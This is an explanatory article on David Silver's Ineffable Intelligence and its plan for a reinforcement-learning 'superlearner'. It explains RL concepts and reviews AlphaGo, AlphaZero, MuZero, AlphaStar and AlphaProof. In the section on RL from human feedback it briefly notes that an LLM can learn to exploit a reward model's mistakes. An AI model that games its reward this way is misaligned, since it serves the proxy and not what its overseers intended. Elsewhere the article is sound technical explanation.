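# David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and the plan for a reinforcement-learning "superlearner"

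## What reinforcement learning is, and how it differs from training a language model

David Silver is a British computer scientist who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, where he worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top players of the board game Go. He now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company founded in November 2025. The company wants to build what he calls a superlearner, a system that would discover all its knowledge and skills from its own experience. This plan is unusual in 2026, when the strongest AI systems are large language models (LLMs), networks that first learn to predict human writing. Many researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic believe that LLMs can still improve a great deal, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

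Reinforcement learning (RL), the technique Silver's company relies on, is training by trial and error, in which actions that lead to more reward become more likely. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'*, compares it to operant conditioning, the psychologists' term for shaping behaviour through its consequences. The comparison fits the basic principle, but RL also has an exact mathematical form.

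### Agent and environment

In reinforcement learning, a learner called the agent acts on an environment, which can be real or simulated. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. The environment then changes, partly because of the action, and returns a new observation and a reward. The reward is a single number, and the agent's only task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run.

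Reinforcement learning could train a robot to pick up empty cans in an office. The robot observes what its camera shows and how much charge its battery holds. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or drive back to the charger. The designer gives it +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. The robot has to learn for itself when to recharge, by running flat a few times and finding that searching on a low battery may earn reward now but lose more later.

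In supervised learning, by contrast, a system learns from examples labelled with the right answer. An RL agent gets only a score for the action it tried, and the score does not show whether another action would have done better. The agent also produces its own data, so if it never goes to the far end of the corridor, it learns nothing about the cans there.

### Return, policy and value

"As much reward as possible over the long run" needs an exact meaning. Researchers usually give it one with the return, G, a weighted sum of the rewards still to come:

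G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the first step from now, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer sets. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent gets rewards of 0 on the first two steps and 1 on the third. The return at the start is then 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. If the reward of 1 had come on the first step instead, the return would have been 1.

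With γ at 0, only the next reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight later rewards carry. A reward of 1 on the hundredth step is worth about 0.00003 at the start if γ is 0.9, and about 0.37 if γ is 0.99. Because a game ends, its designer can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards. A system that goes on learning indefinitely has no last step, so the plain sum could grow without limit. Discounting keeps the sum finite. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth 10 when γ is 0.9.

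The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions. The policy often assigns probabilities to actions, such as 0.7 to searching and 0.3 to recharging when the battery is low. The value of a situation, or "state", is the return the agent can expect from then on if it follows its policy. An action can bring no immediate reward and still lead to a state of high value. The robot collects no cans while driving back to the charger, so its reward is zero, but a full battery lets it collect more cans later. A good agent therefore considers both the immediate reward of an action and the value of the state it leads to. Values are harder to determine because the agent receives rewards directly from the environment but has to estimate values from experience.

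One standard method corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. Whenever the agent moves from one state to another, it applies this rule:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × value of next state − old estimate)

The step size α (alpha) is a small number that sets how far one experience can shift the estimate. Suppose the old estimate is 0.50, the next state has a value of 0.80, the move brings no immediate reward, γ is again 0.9 and α is 0.1. The next state, discounted by one step, is worth 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, which is 0.22 more than the old estimate. The agent raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, or 0.022, to 0.522. It has learned from a move that earned no reward, because the move led to a better state than expected. If it made the same move ten times in all, and the next state's value stayed at 0.80, the estimate would rise to about 0.64 and keep approaching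 0.72 with further repetitions. A larger step size would make the estimate rise faster, but it would also let a single lucky or unlucky visit distort it more.

Researchers call this temporal-difference learning because the correction comes from the difference between two successive predictions. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a commute. A driver leaves the highway and expects to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and estimates that 10 minutes remain. The whole trip from the highway takes 23 minutes. A learner that waits for the final outcome finds out only on reaching home that its estimate was 8 minutes too low. A temporal-difference learner makes a first correction while still behind the truck, because the 10 minutes elapsed and the 10 remaining add up to 20, which is 5 more than predicted.

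Richard Sutton, who later supervised Silver's doctorate, argued in a 1988 paper that such methods converge faster and predict better than conventional ones. He traced their earliest use to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959.

For a small problem, a table can store one value per state. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, so no program can visit more than a tiny fraction of them. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network, which applies what it learns about one position to similar ones, and his program eventually played better than the best humans. A neural network can represent the policy, the value estimate or both. Some agents pick the action with the highest estimated value, while others adjust the policy directly, making an action more probable when it turned out better than expected. An agent may also have a world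 model, which learns to predict how the environment will respond to an action, although the value update above doesn't require one. The agent can use this model to try out moves before making them.

### Exploration and delayed reward

Suppose an agent can play two slot machines. The left one pays out on 40 percent of plays and the right one on 60 percent, but the agent does not have these figures. It tries each machine once. There is a 16 percent chance (0.4 × 0.4) that the left machine pays and the right one does not. An agent that always plays the machine with the better average will then play the left one forever, because the left machine's average can fall but never reach zero, and the right machine's average stays at zero.

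Every RL agent has to balance exploitation, which is choosing what has worked best so far, against exploration, which is trying something else to learn about it. A simple approach is to pick a machine at random on one play in ten. The agent will discover the better machine sooner or later, but it will keep wasting about one play in twenty on the worse one, long after it has nothing more to learn there.

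Random exploration works well enough for two slot machines, but it fails when reward arrives only after a long run of correct choices. In a maze with twenty forks, each with two paths, where one wrong turn ends the attempt and the only reward is at the exit, an agent that chooses at random will get out about once in a million attempts. If all its value estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until that first success, because the rewards and estimates used in each update are all zero.

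Even after the agent succeeds, it must work out which of its actions earned the reward, a problem researchers call credit assignment. A chess player who loses after forty moves may have made thirty-nine good ones, and the result alone does not show which was the mistake. Under the one-step rule above, information about the reward travels back slowly. The first escape from the maze changes only the estimate for the last fork, the second reaches the fork before it, and the estimate for the first fork does not change until the twentieth escape. Variants of the rule speed this up by carrying reward back over several steps at once, but the agent still has to find the exit first.

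A designer can also give smaller rewards along the way, such as points for each captured chess piece. But the agent may then learn to capture pieces and still lose the game. Rewarding only wins is safer, but it makes learning much harder.

### How developers train a language model

An LLM starts with many right answers to learn from. Its first and largest training stage, pre-training, uses human-made data. For most of today's models, that data is mainly huge amounts of internet text, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round*.

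At each position in this text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the network to make the token the human writer used more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that token's probability, which is 1.61 for a probability of 20 percent and 0.69 for 50 percent. Every token provides an immediate correction, so there is no delayed reward and no need to explore. The model's guesses also don't affect the text that comes next.

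After pre-training, a model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on requests paired with good answers. They train it to predict those answers in the same way as before, so it is still learning by imitation.

RL usually comes after that. In RL from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these ratings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people would probably prefer. (In the common formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73 percent chance of being preferred.) The LLM then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the LLM can learn to exploit its mistakes,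 so developers commonly penalize the LLM for differing too much from the model they started with.

For some tasks, an automatic check can replace the ratings. The check might be whether the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a proof checker accepts a proof. A reward based on such a check is called a verifiable reward. Suppose the LLM writes eight solutions to one problem and two pass. Training then raises the probability of those two and lowers that of the other six. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, as long as it sometimes succeeds by itself.

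All the terms of RL apply here. The LLM is the policy, the text so far is the state, each new token is an action, and the reward typically comes once, at the end. A 5,000-token solution graded only on its result has the same credit assignment problem as a game of chess, but with far more moves.

### Human data or none

Leading LLMs are already trained with RL, and much of their recent progress in mathematics and programming depends on it. The Decoder reports that Silver had a central role in building Google's Gemini models. He and the LLM developers agree that RL is useful but disagree about where it should start. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the superlearner as "No pre-training. No imitation." They are partners at Sequoia Capital, which invested in the company, so they have an interest in a sharp contrast, but the description fits Silver's view that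 LLMs are fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge.

Every RL agent has to start with some policy, but RL theory does not restrict where that policy comes from. An LLM in its RL stage starts with a policy learned from human text. A superlearner would have to start with one not derived from such text, in the simplest case a random policy.

A model pre-trained on human data can find rewards that random exploration would almost never reach. Suppose a question has only one accepted answer, which is ten tokens long. A policy that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce it about once in 10⁴⁷ tries. A pre-trained model may produce it once in ten or a hundred tries, which gives it rewards to learn from. This is a strong argument for human data wherever the agent has to act through language. It is weaker in Go, where a player has at most a few hundred moves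 to choose from and every game ends with a result, even between two beginners.

The drawback of starting from human text is that the model then mostly tries things that resemble human text. If a better method is very different from anything people have written, the model may never try it and so never receive the reward that would reinforce it. This is a plausible reading of Silver's objection in RL terms. Sutton is also looking for another route. He has cofounded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes the company's goal as agents that continuously learn from their own experience "rather than from us".

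Training without human data would still require people to make many decisions. In RL, the person who trains the model sets the reward, as Kahn points out, and someone also has to supply the environment. The rules of Go provide both. The superlearner is meant to learn in what Huang and Lin call "a world built to teach it", and Ineffable Intelligence would first have to build that world or find a suitable one.

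## 2013 to 2025: what Silver's game and proof systems learned with and without human data

Video games, like Go, come with an environment and a reward, because the software responds to every action and keeps score. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Silver and his coauthors at DeepMind, the London company that later became part of Google DeepMind, trained neural networks to play Atari 2600 games. Each network received only the raw pixels on the screen and the score, with no examples of human play. It estimated the value of each joystick action with Q-learning, a relative of the temporal-difference rule. It also trained on random samples of its stored past experience, a technique called experience replay. This makes learning steadier, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and add little new information.

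Many Atari games award points within seconds, but Go gives its only reward at the end of the game, often after two hundred moves or more, and a good player has to look far ahead. For Go, Silver's team therefore combined RL with search, in which a program tries out sequences of moves before choosing its next move.

### AlphaGo and move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board wins. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) described AlphaGo in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. AlphaGo had one neural network for the policy and another for the value. They first trained the policy network to predict the moves of human experts. Then they improved it through self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself, and trained the value network to predict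 the winners of those games. During a match, both networks guided AlphaGo's search. The program also judged positions with rollouts, playing them out quickly to the end with a simpler policy.

AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In the second game, which AlphaGo won, its move 37 was so unusual that expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo estimated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would choose that move.

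Move 37 is now the standard example of AI finding a good idea that people had missed. The version of AlphaGo that played it had started from human games, and self-play and search then enabled it to find the move. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that RL can take a program beyond human play, but it gives little support to the claim that the program has to start without human data.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned

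The next version started from random play. Google DeepMind (2017) announced it as a step towards algorithms that need no human input, on the grounds that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, called it AlphaGo Zero. It has a single neural network, whose input is the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to play. The network has two outputs:

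- **p**, a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing
- **v**, a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is, where −1 is a certain loss and 1 a certain win

The network's first suggestion is often poor, so AlphaGo Zero improves on it with Monte Carlo tree search. For each move in a training game, the program runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves the search has already considered until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates this position once, and the program uses the resulting value v to update its estimate of every move along the path.

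At each step of a simulation, the program picks the move with the highest score under this rule:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move, N is the number of simulations that have passed through the current position, and n is the number of those that chose the move. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried.

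Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a Q of 0.50, a P of 0.10 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.50 + 0.10 × 10 / 61, or about 0.52. Move B has a lower Q of 0.40, but the network gave it a P of 0.40, and the search has tried it only 3 times. Its score is 0.40 + 0.40 × 10 / 4 = 1.40, so the search tries B. B's bonus shrinks with every visit, and if its average stays at 0.40, the search goes back to A after about 35 more tries. If B's Q rises instead, the search stays with B. The search is again balancing exploration and exploitation, this time among moves that the program only simulates.

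Under this rule, training on human data can narrow a search. A network trained only to predict human moves would give a move like move 37 a P of about 0.0001. With c at 1, the bonus for trying that move for the first time is 0.001 after 100 simulations and reaches 0.1 only after a million. AlphaGo Zero does not learn from human games, but self-play could also narrow its search. To prevent this, it replaces a quarter of P with random noise at the start of each search during self-play, so that it may try any legal move.

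After the 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into a new list of probabilities, π. A move that received half of the visits gets a probability of 0.5. For the first 30 moves of a training game, AlphaGo Zero picks moves at random according to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move. When the game ends, the program records a result, z, for each position. It is 1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost.

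Training then adjusts the network to reduce this error, or loss:

loss = (z − v)² − π·log p + regularisation

The first term compares the predicted result with the real one. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities with those of the search. To calculate it, the program multiplies each move's probability in π by the logarithm of its probability in p, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Suppose the search gave the three legal moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gave them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The term is then about 1.15. If the network had matched the search exactly, the term would have been about 0.80, the lowest possible value for this π. The regularisation term adds a small penalty for large network weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

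The second term has the same form as the error measure in LLM pre-training, but the target comes from the program's own search instead of a human writer. This works because the search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestion. The network learns to suggest those moves first, which makes the next search stronger and its targets better. The results of finished games keep this loop directed at winning. At the start, when p and v are both meaningless, these results are the only information about which positions are good.

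The training program ran these steps in parallel. The best network so far played 25,000 games per round, while another process trained a new version on positions from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 updates, the new version played 400 games against the current best and had to win more than 55 percent to replace it.

### Results, and where the improvement came from

AlphaGo Zero's first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. At the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Lee Sedol match. It used 4 TPUs, Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

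A second run used a network with twice as many layers, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated the resulting program and its predecessors on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Program | Started from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
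| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | 3,055 |

Without search, the fully trained network was slightly weaker than AlphaGo Fan. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to the program's rating.

AlphaGo Zero had a better network than AlphaGo Lee, though investors' accounts tend to credit its 100–0 result to the absence of human games alone. To measure how much the network mattered, Silver's team trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. AlphaGo Lee's design had separate policy and value networks of an older type. Changing to a residual network, whose shortcuts between layers make it possible to train much deeper networks, added over 600 Elo points. Combining policy and value in a single network added about 600 more. Since all four learned from the same games, neither gain came from dropping human data.

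AlphaGo Master provides a second check. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started training on human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's rollouts and handcrafted input features. Master was 1,119 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and it beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero was another 327 points stronger and beat Master by 89 games to 11. So a program that started from human data achieved more than three quarters of the gain from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Zero. The remaining 327 points reflect the removal of human games, handcrafted features and rollouts together, and no experiment in the paper separates their effects.

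In another comparison, Silver's team trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human players. It was stronger than the self-taught network at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours. The imitation network remained better at predicting human moves, matching professionals' choices in 54 percent of positions, against 49 percent for the self-taught network after three days. Self-play was better than imitation alone, but the comparison did not test a program that imitates first and then learns from self-play, which is how developers train LLMs today. Master is closer to that case, and it came within 327 points of AlphaGo Zero.

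AlphaGo Zero did not need human games to learn Go. After three hours of training, it was greedily capturing stones, as a human beginner does. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of keeping groups of stones alive and of influence over territory. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later came to prefer previously unknown variations. Human players learn early about ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training.

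People gave AlphaGo Zero no examples of how to play well, but they did supply some other knowledge. The program had the exact rules of Go, which it used to work out the position after each simulated move and to score finished games. The network's structure matched the grid of the board, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

### AlphaZero and MuZero

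Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed more of this knowledge in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same algorithm and almost identical settings. It did not use symmetry, because pawns move in only one direction, and it predicted the average result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in a draw. It also dropped the 400-game tests and updated a single network continuously.

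AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. It overtook the shogi program Elmo in under two hours and AlphaGo Lee in eight. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, and Elmo with 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses. It won 60 games and lost 40 against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

The training times were short because the program played on 5,000 TPUs at once, with another 64 training the networks. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. During play, AlphaZero searched much more selectively than its opponents, examining 80,000 chess positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

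AlphaZero used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, but Silver's team trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained for chess or shogi cannot play Go well. A superlearner would have to carry what it learned in one area over to others.

AlphaZero also needed the rules to look ahead. Outside games, an agent rarely has exact rules for what its actions will do. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learned a world model to look ahead with. One part of its network turns an observation, such as a board position or a screen image, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next hidden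 state. A third part predicts the policy and value from any hidden state. MuZero runs a tree search much like AlphaZero's on these predictions, without using the rules for the moves it simulates.

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of a real game and predicts five steps ahead using the actions taken in that game. It then corrects its predictions of reward, value and policy. It never has to predict the next screen image, so in an Atari game the hidden state can leave out a moving background that doesn't affect the score. This makes the model easier to learn, because it only has to represent what matters for choosing actions.

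MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned 57 Atari games and beat the previous best system on 42 of them. Its median Atari score was about 20 times that of human testers, on a scale where random play counts as 0. Training took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A version that reused old experience more thoroughly took only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play, and its median score was roughly 7 times the human score.

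MuZero's learned model worked better in some environments than in others. In Go, MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds per move, but it could search for ten seconds as effectively as AlphaZero, which was given the exact rules. In Atari games, more search brought only small improvements and stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may have been less accurate for Atari. Their model was also deterministic, predicting one outcome for each action, and they left chance events for later work.

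Of these systems, MuZero is the closest to an agent that learns for itself how its world behaves, but its learned model replaced the simulator only during search. To collect experience, MuZero still had to play real games in software that enforced the rules and provided the rewards. In a field without such software, a similar system would need another source of experience.

### AlphaStar needed human games

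Silver's team had less success without human data in StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time. Each player sees only the map near their own units. An agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, against at most 362 in Go, and takes thousands of actions in a game. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) presented AlphaStar, which ranked above 99.8 percent of human players on the game's official servers. Silver was one of the paper's two corresponding authors.

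AlphaStar first learned to imitate human play from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone placed it above 84 percent of human players. It then trained with RL for 44 days, receiving a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

In StarCraft, strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. With simple self-play, where an agent only plays its latest copy, it can therefore cycle through strategies without getting better overall. To avoid this, AlphaStar trained in a league of almost 900 players. Most were frozen copies of earlier agents, and some came from "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others.

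This RL stage used human data throughout. The agents started from the imitation network and received a penalty whenever their action probabilities moved away from that network's. They also sometimes earned an extra reward for following a strategy from a recorded human game, such as the order in which the player constructed buildings. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of removing these elements.

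| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, only RL | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, and the easiest opponent built into the game has 418. RL without any human data reached only 149, so that agent was weaker than the easiest opponent. The human starting point made the largest difference, raising RL's result to 1,020. Surprisingly, RL added only 84 points to imitation when the agent was free to move away from human play. The penalty for moving away, the same kind used in RL from human feedback, added another 380.

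AlphaStar depended on human data because exploration is hard in StarCraft. If an agent that fights well with ground units starts to build aircraft, it will at first use them badly and lose more games, so RL will steer it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to build and control them well over thousands of steps, which is very unlikely to happen through random variation. The human recordings contained many complete strategies that AlphaStar would probably never have found by itself.

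The test covered only one map and one pairing of the game's three factions, with a fixed amount of training and the same basic learning method throughout. An improved method of exploration might do much better without human data. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team game of similar difficulty, learned through self-play without imitating human games and beat a professional team. But it still relied on human knowledge, because people designed its rewards by hand and its developers simplified some of the rules.

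### AlphaProof started as a language model

Mathematics is a more important test for Silver's plan, because proofs matter outside games and there are unlimited possible theorems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The state is whatever remains to be proved, and an action is a "tactic", a line of text that specifies the next step. Each tactic brings a reward of −1, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a tactic splits a problem into parts, only the part with the longest proof counts. For example, if one part takes 3 more steps and the other takes 7, the return from there is −7 instead of −10. This encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

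AlphaProof tries out tactics using a tree search based on AlphaZero's, with a 3-billion-parameter network that suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. But this network learned from human data before RL began. It was first pre-trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written for Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics.

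AlphaProof also needed problems to practise on. In Go, every training game starts from the same empty board and an opponent of equal strength is always available, but mathematics has no such starting point, and people had written far too few problems in Lean. The team trained a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It produced many different translations of each problem, for a total of about 80 million Lean statements.

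Many translations were wrong. On a sample of 50 Olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 percent of the time. A mistranslated problem could still be useful because it was usually a different statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. Training prioritized new problems and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. This served a similar purpose to self-play, in which the opponent becomes stronger as the agent does.

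The RL stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Producing the translations took another 100,000 TPU-days. Lean checked every attempt, and the network learned from the proofs and disproofs that passed. Ten percent of each training batch still came from the human proofs in Mathlib. By the end of training, AlphaProof solved about 30 percent of a set of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach this level even with far more search.

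For hard problems, AlphaProof could keep learning after its main training. Gemini wrote simpler, more general or otherwise related versions of a problem, and AlphaProof trained on hundreds of thousands of them before returning to the original. Using up to 500 TPU-days per problem this way, it solved 58 percent of the past Olympiad problems, compared with 44 percent using 12 TPU-hours of search alone.

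At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. According to Google DeepMind (2024), 58 of the 609 contestants won gold. No AI system had reached any medal standard before, though LLM-based systems have since gone well beyond this level.

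AlphaProof also had help at the contest. Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Some problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all functions" with a certain property, and for these Gemini proposed 500 possible answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99 percent of the wrong answers to one problem and 98 percent of those to another, but only 7 percent of those to the hardest. Each of its three solutions took two to three days of additional training, while human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. AlphaProof solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

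AlphaProof shows that RL with a reliable checker can take a system far beyond the proofs it first imitated, but not that the system could have succeeded without them. Hubert and colleagues call pre-training an "essential foundation" for the later stages, but they report no version that started from random actions. A comparison like AlphaStar's would have shown how much the human text contributed. Without human examples, AlphaProof would have had to discover even Lean's syntax by chance, because it writes its actions as text.

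### Cheap simulation and a clear result

All these systems could practise on a scale no person could match. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero finished an average of about 19 games per second. Each AlphaStar agent played 16,000 StarCraft matches at once during training. A lost game used only computing time, and the agents could start again immediately.

The systems' results could also be determined without human judgment. Go has a scoring rule, StarCraft ends when a player has lost every building, and Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. This let the systems learn from strategies that no human had judged beforehand, including ones an expert might have dismissed. If people had rated AlphaGo's moves one by one, they might well have marked move 37 as a mistake.

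AlphaStar had both of these advantages and still depended on human games, so they are not enough when good strategies are hard to find. Even random play in Go produces a winner in every game, but a random StarCraft player would rarely destroy all of an opponent's buildings, so it would learn very little from its early games.

Many of the problems people most want AI to solve lack even the advantages AlphaStar had. A clinical trial can take years to produce one result, and doctors may still disagree about whether the drug's benefits outweigh its side effects.

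## 2021 to 2025: the argument for learning from experience

Silver's reasons for expecting RL to work beyond games build on *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which his former supervisor, Sutton, argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on researchers' knowledge of a problem. In chess, a program using massive search defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Search and self-play brought similar success in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Each time, built-in knowledge helped at first, but progress levelled off until search or learning on a larger scale brought a breakthrough. Sutton concluded that developers should build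 in only the methods for making discoveries and leave the discoveries to the machine.

All these examples concern knowledge that researchers programmed by hand. The lesson applies less clearly to human data, because the winning speech recognisers learned from recordings of people. Many researchers see LLMs as confirming the bitter lesson. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this view to Sutton, who answered that LLMs use massive computing power but also rely on a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He accepted that developers could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly, perhaps because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. AlphaGo is an exception, since it started from human games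 and Silver's team dropped them in the next version.

### One reward for every ability

*The Bitter Lesson* leaves open what a general system should learn to do. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposed that it only needs to maximise reward. The paper's hypothesis is that perception, language and every other part of intelligence can be explained as ways of earning reward. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember the places. It also needs some social skill to mislead other squirrels about where its nuts are.

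Silver and colleagues claim that abilities would appear without anyone rewarding them directly. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer can train almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour, such as giving a point for every grammatical sentence. They imagine an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, invent new tools and eventually build a company. On this view, the choice of reward matters little for intelligence as long as the environment is rich enough.

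| Ability | A common way to define or train it | How reward could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Classifying labelled images | Mistaking a crocodile for a log costs reward, and costs more when swimming than when walking |
| Social skill | Finding the equilibrium of a game | An agent gains by predicting and influencing others, and by exploiting their mistakes |
| Language | Predicting text | Words change what listeners do, as when a salesperson learns which ones sell |
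| Generalisation | Transferring a solution from one task to another | A long life in one complex world keeps presenting new situations |

Part of the hypothesis is that if an environment demands an ability for the highest reward, any agent that earns that reward must have the ability. This is true almost by definition. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the thesis so vague as to be almost meaningless, and criticized Silver's team for repeating it instead of offering specific evidence.

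The second idea is a prediction that an agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment will find such behaviour. Silver and his colleagues call this a conjecture. They give no guarantee of how much experience the agent would need, and they accept that learning will fail in some environments. A richer environment demands more abilities but can also make them harder to discover, as when AlphaStar failed to learn StarCraft without human games.

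The 2021 paper also allows for knowledge that an agent has from the start. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution gave the gazelle this knowledge, and a designer would have to give an artificial agent its equivalent. But the paper already contains Silver's objection to relying on recorded behaviour. A large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

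### Can a single number represent several goals?

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed of these replies. It argues that an intelligent agent has to balance conflicting objectives and should therefore receive a list of rewards (a vector), one for each objective, instead of a single number (a scalar).

Silver and colleagues had suggested that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. A known limitation of weighting is that it can rule out a compromise between them. Suppose a delivery robot can learn three policies. A scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, B scores 0 and 10, and C scores 4 on both. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, A's total is 10w, B's is 10(1 − w) and C's is always 4. Whatever w is, either A or B totals at least 5, so the robot will never choose C. Most owners would probably prefer a robot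 that follows C to one that is reckless or hardly moves.

This rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number reward. The designer could use the lower of the two scores as the reward, which gives C 4 points and the others none. But the robot may have to finish its whole shift before anyone can calculate both scores, so the reward would arrive late and be harder to learn from.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities, such as putting any improvement in safety before any gain in output. A large penalty can approximate such a priority. If output never exceeds 1,000 units, a penalty of 1,001 per accident makes one certain accident worse than any loss of output. But a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident then lowers the expected reward by only about 0.1 units, so the agent would accept that risk for one more unit of output.

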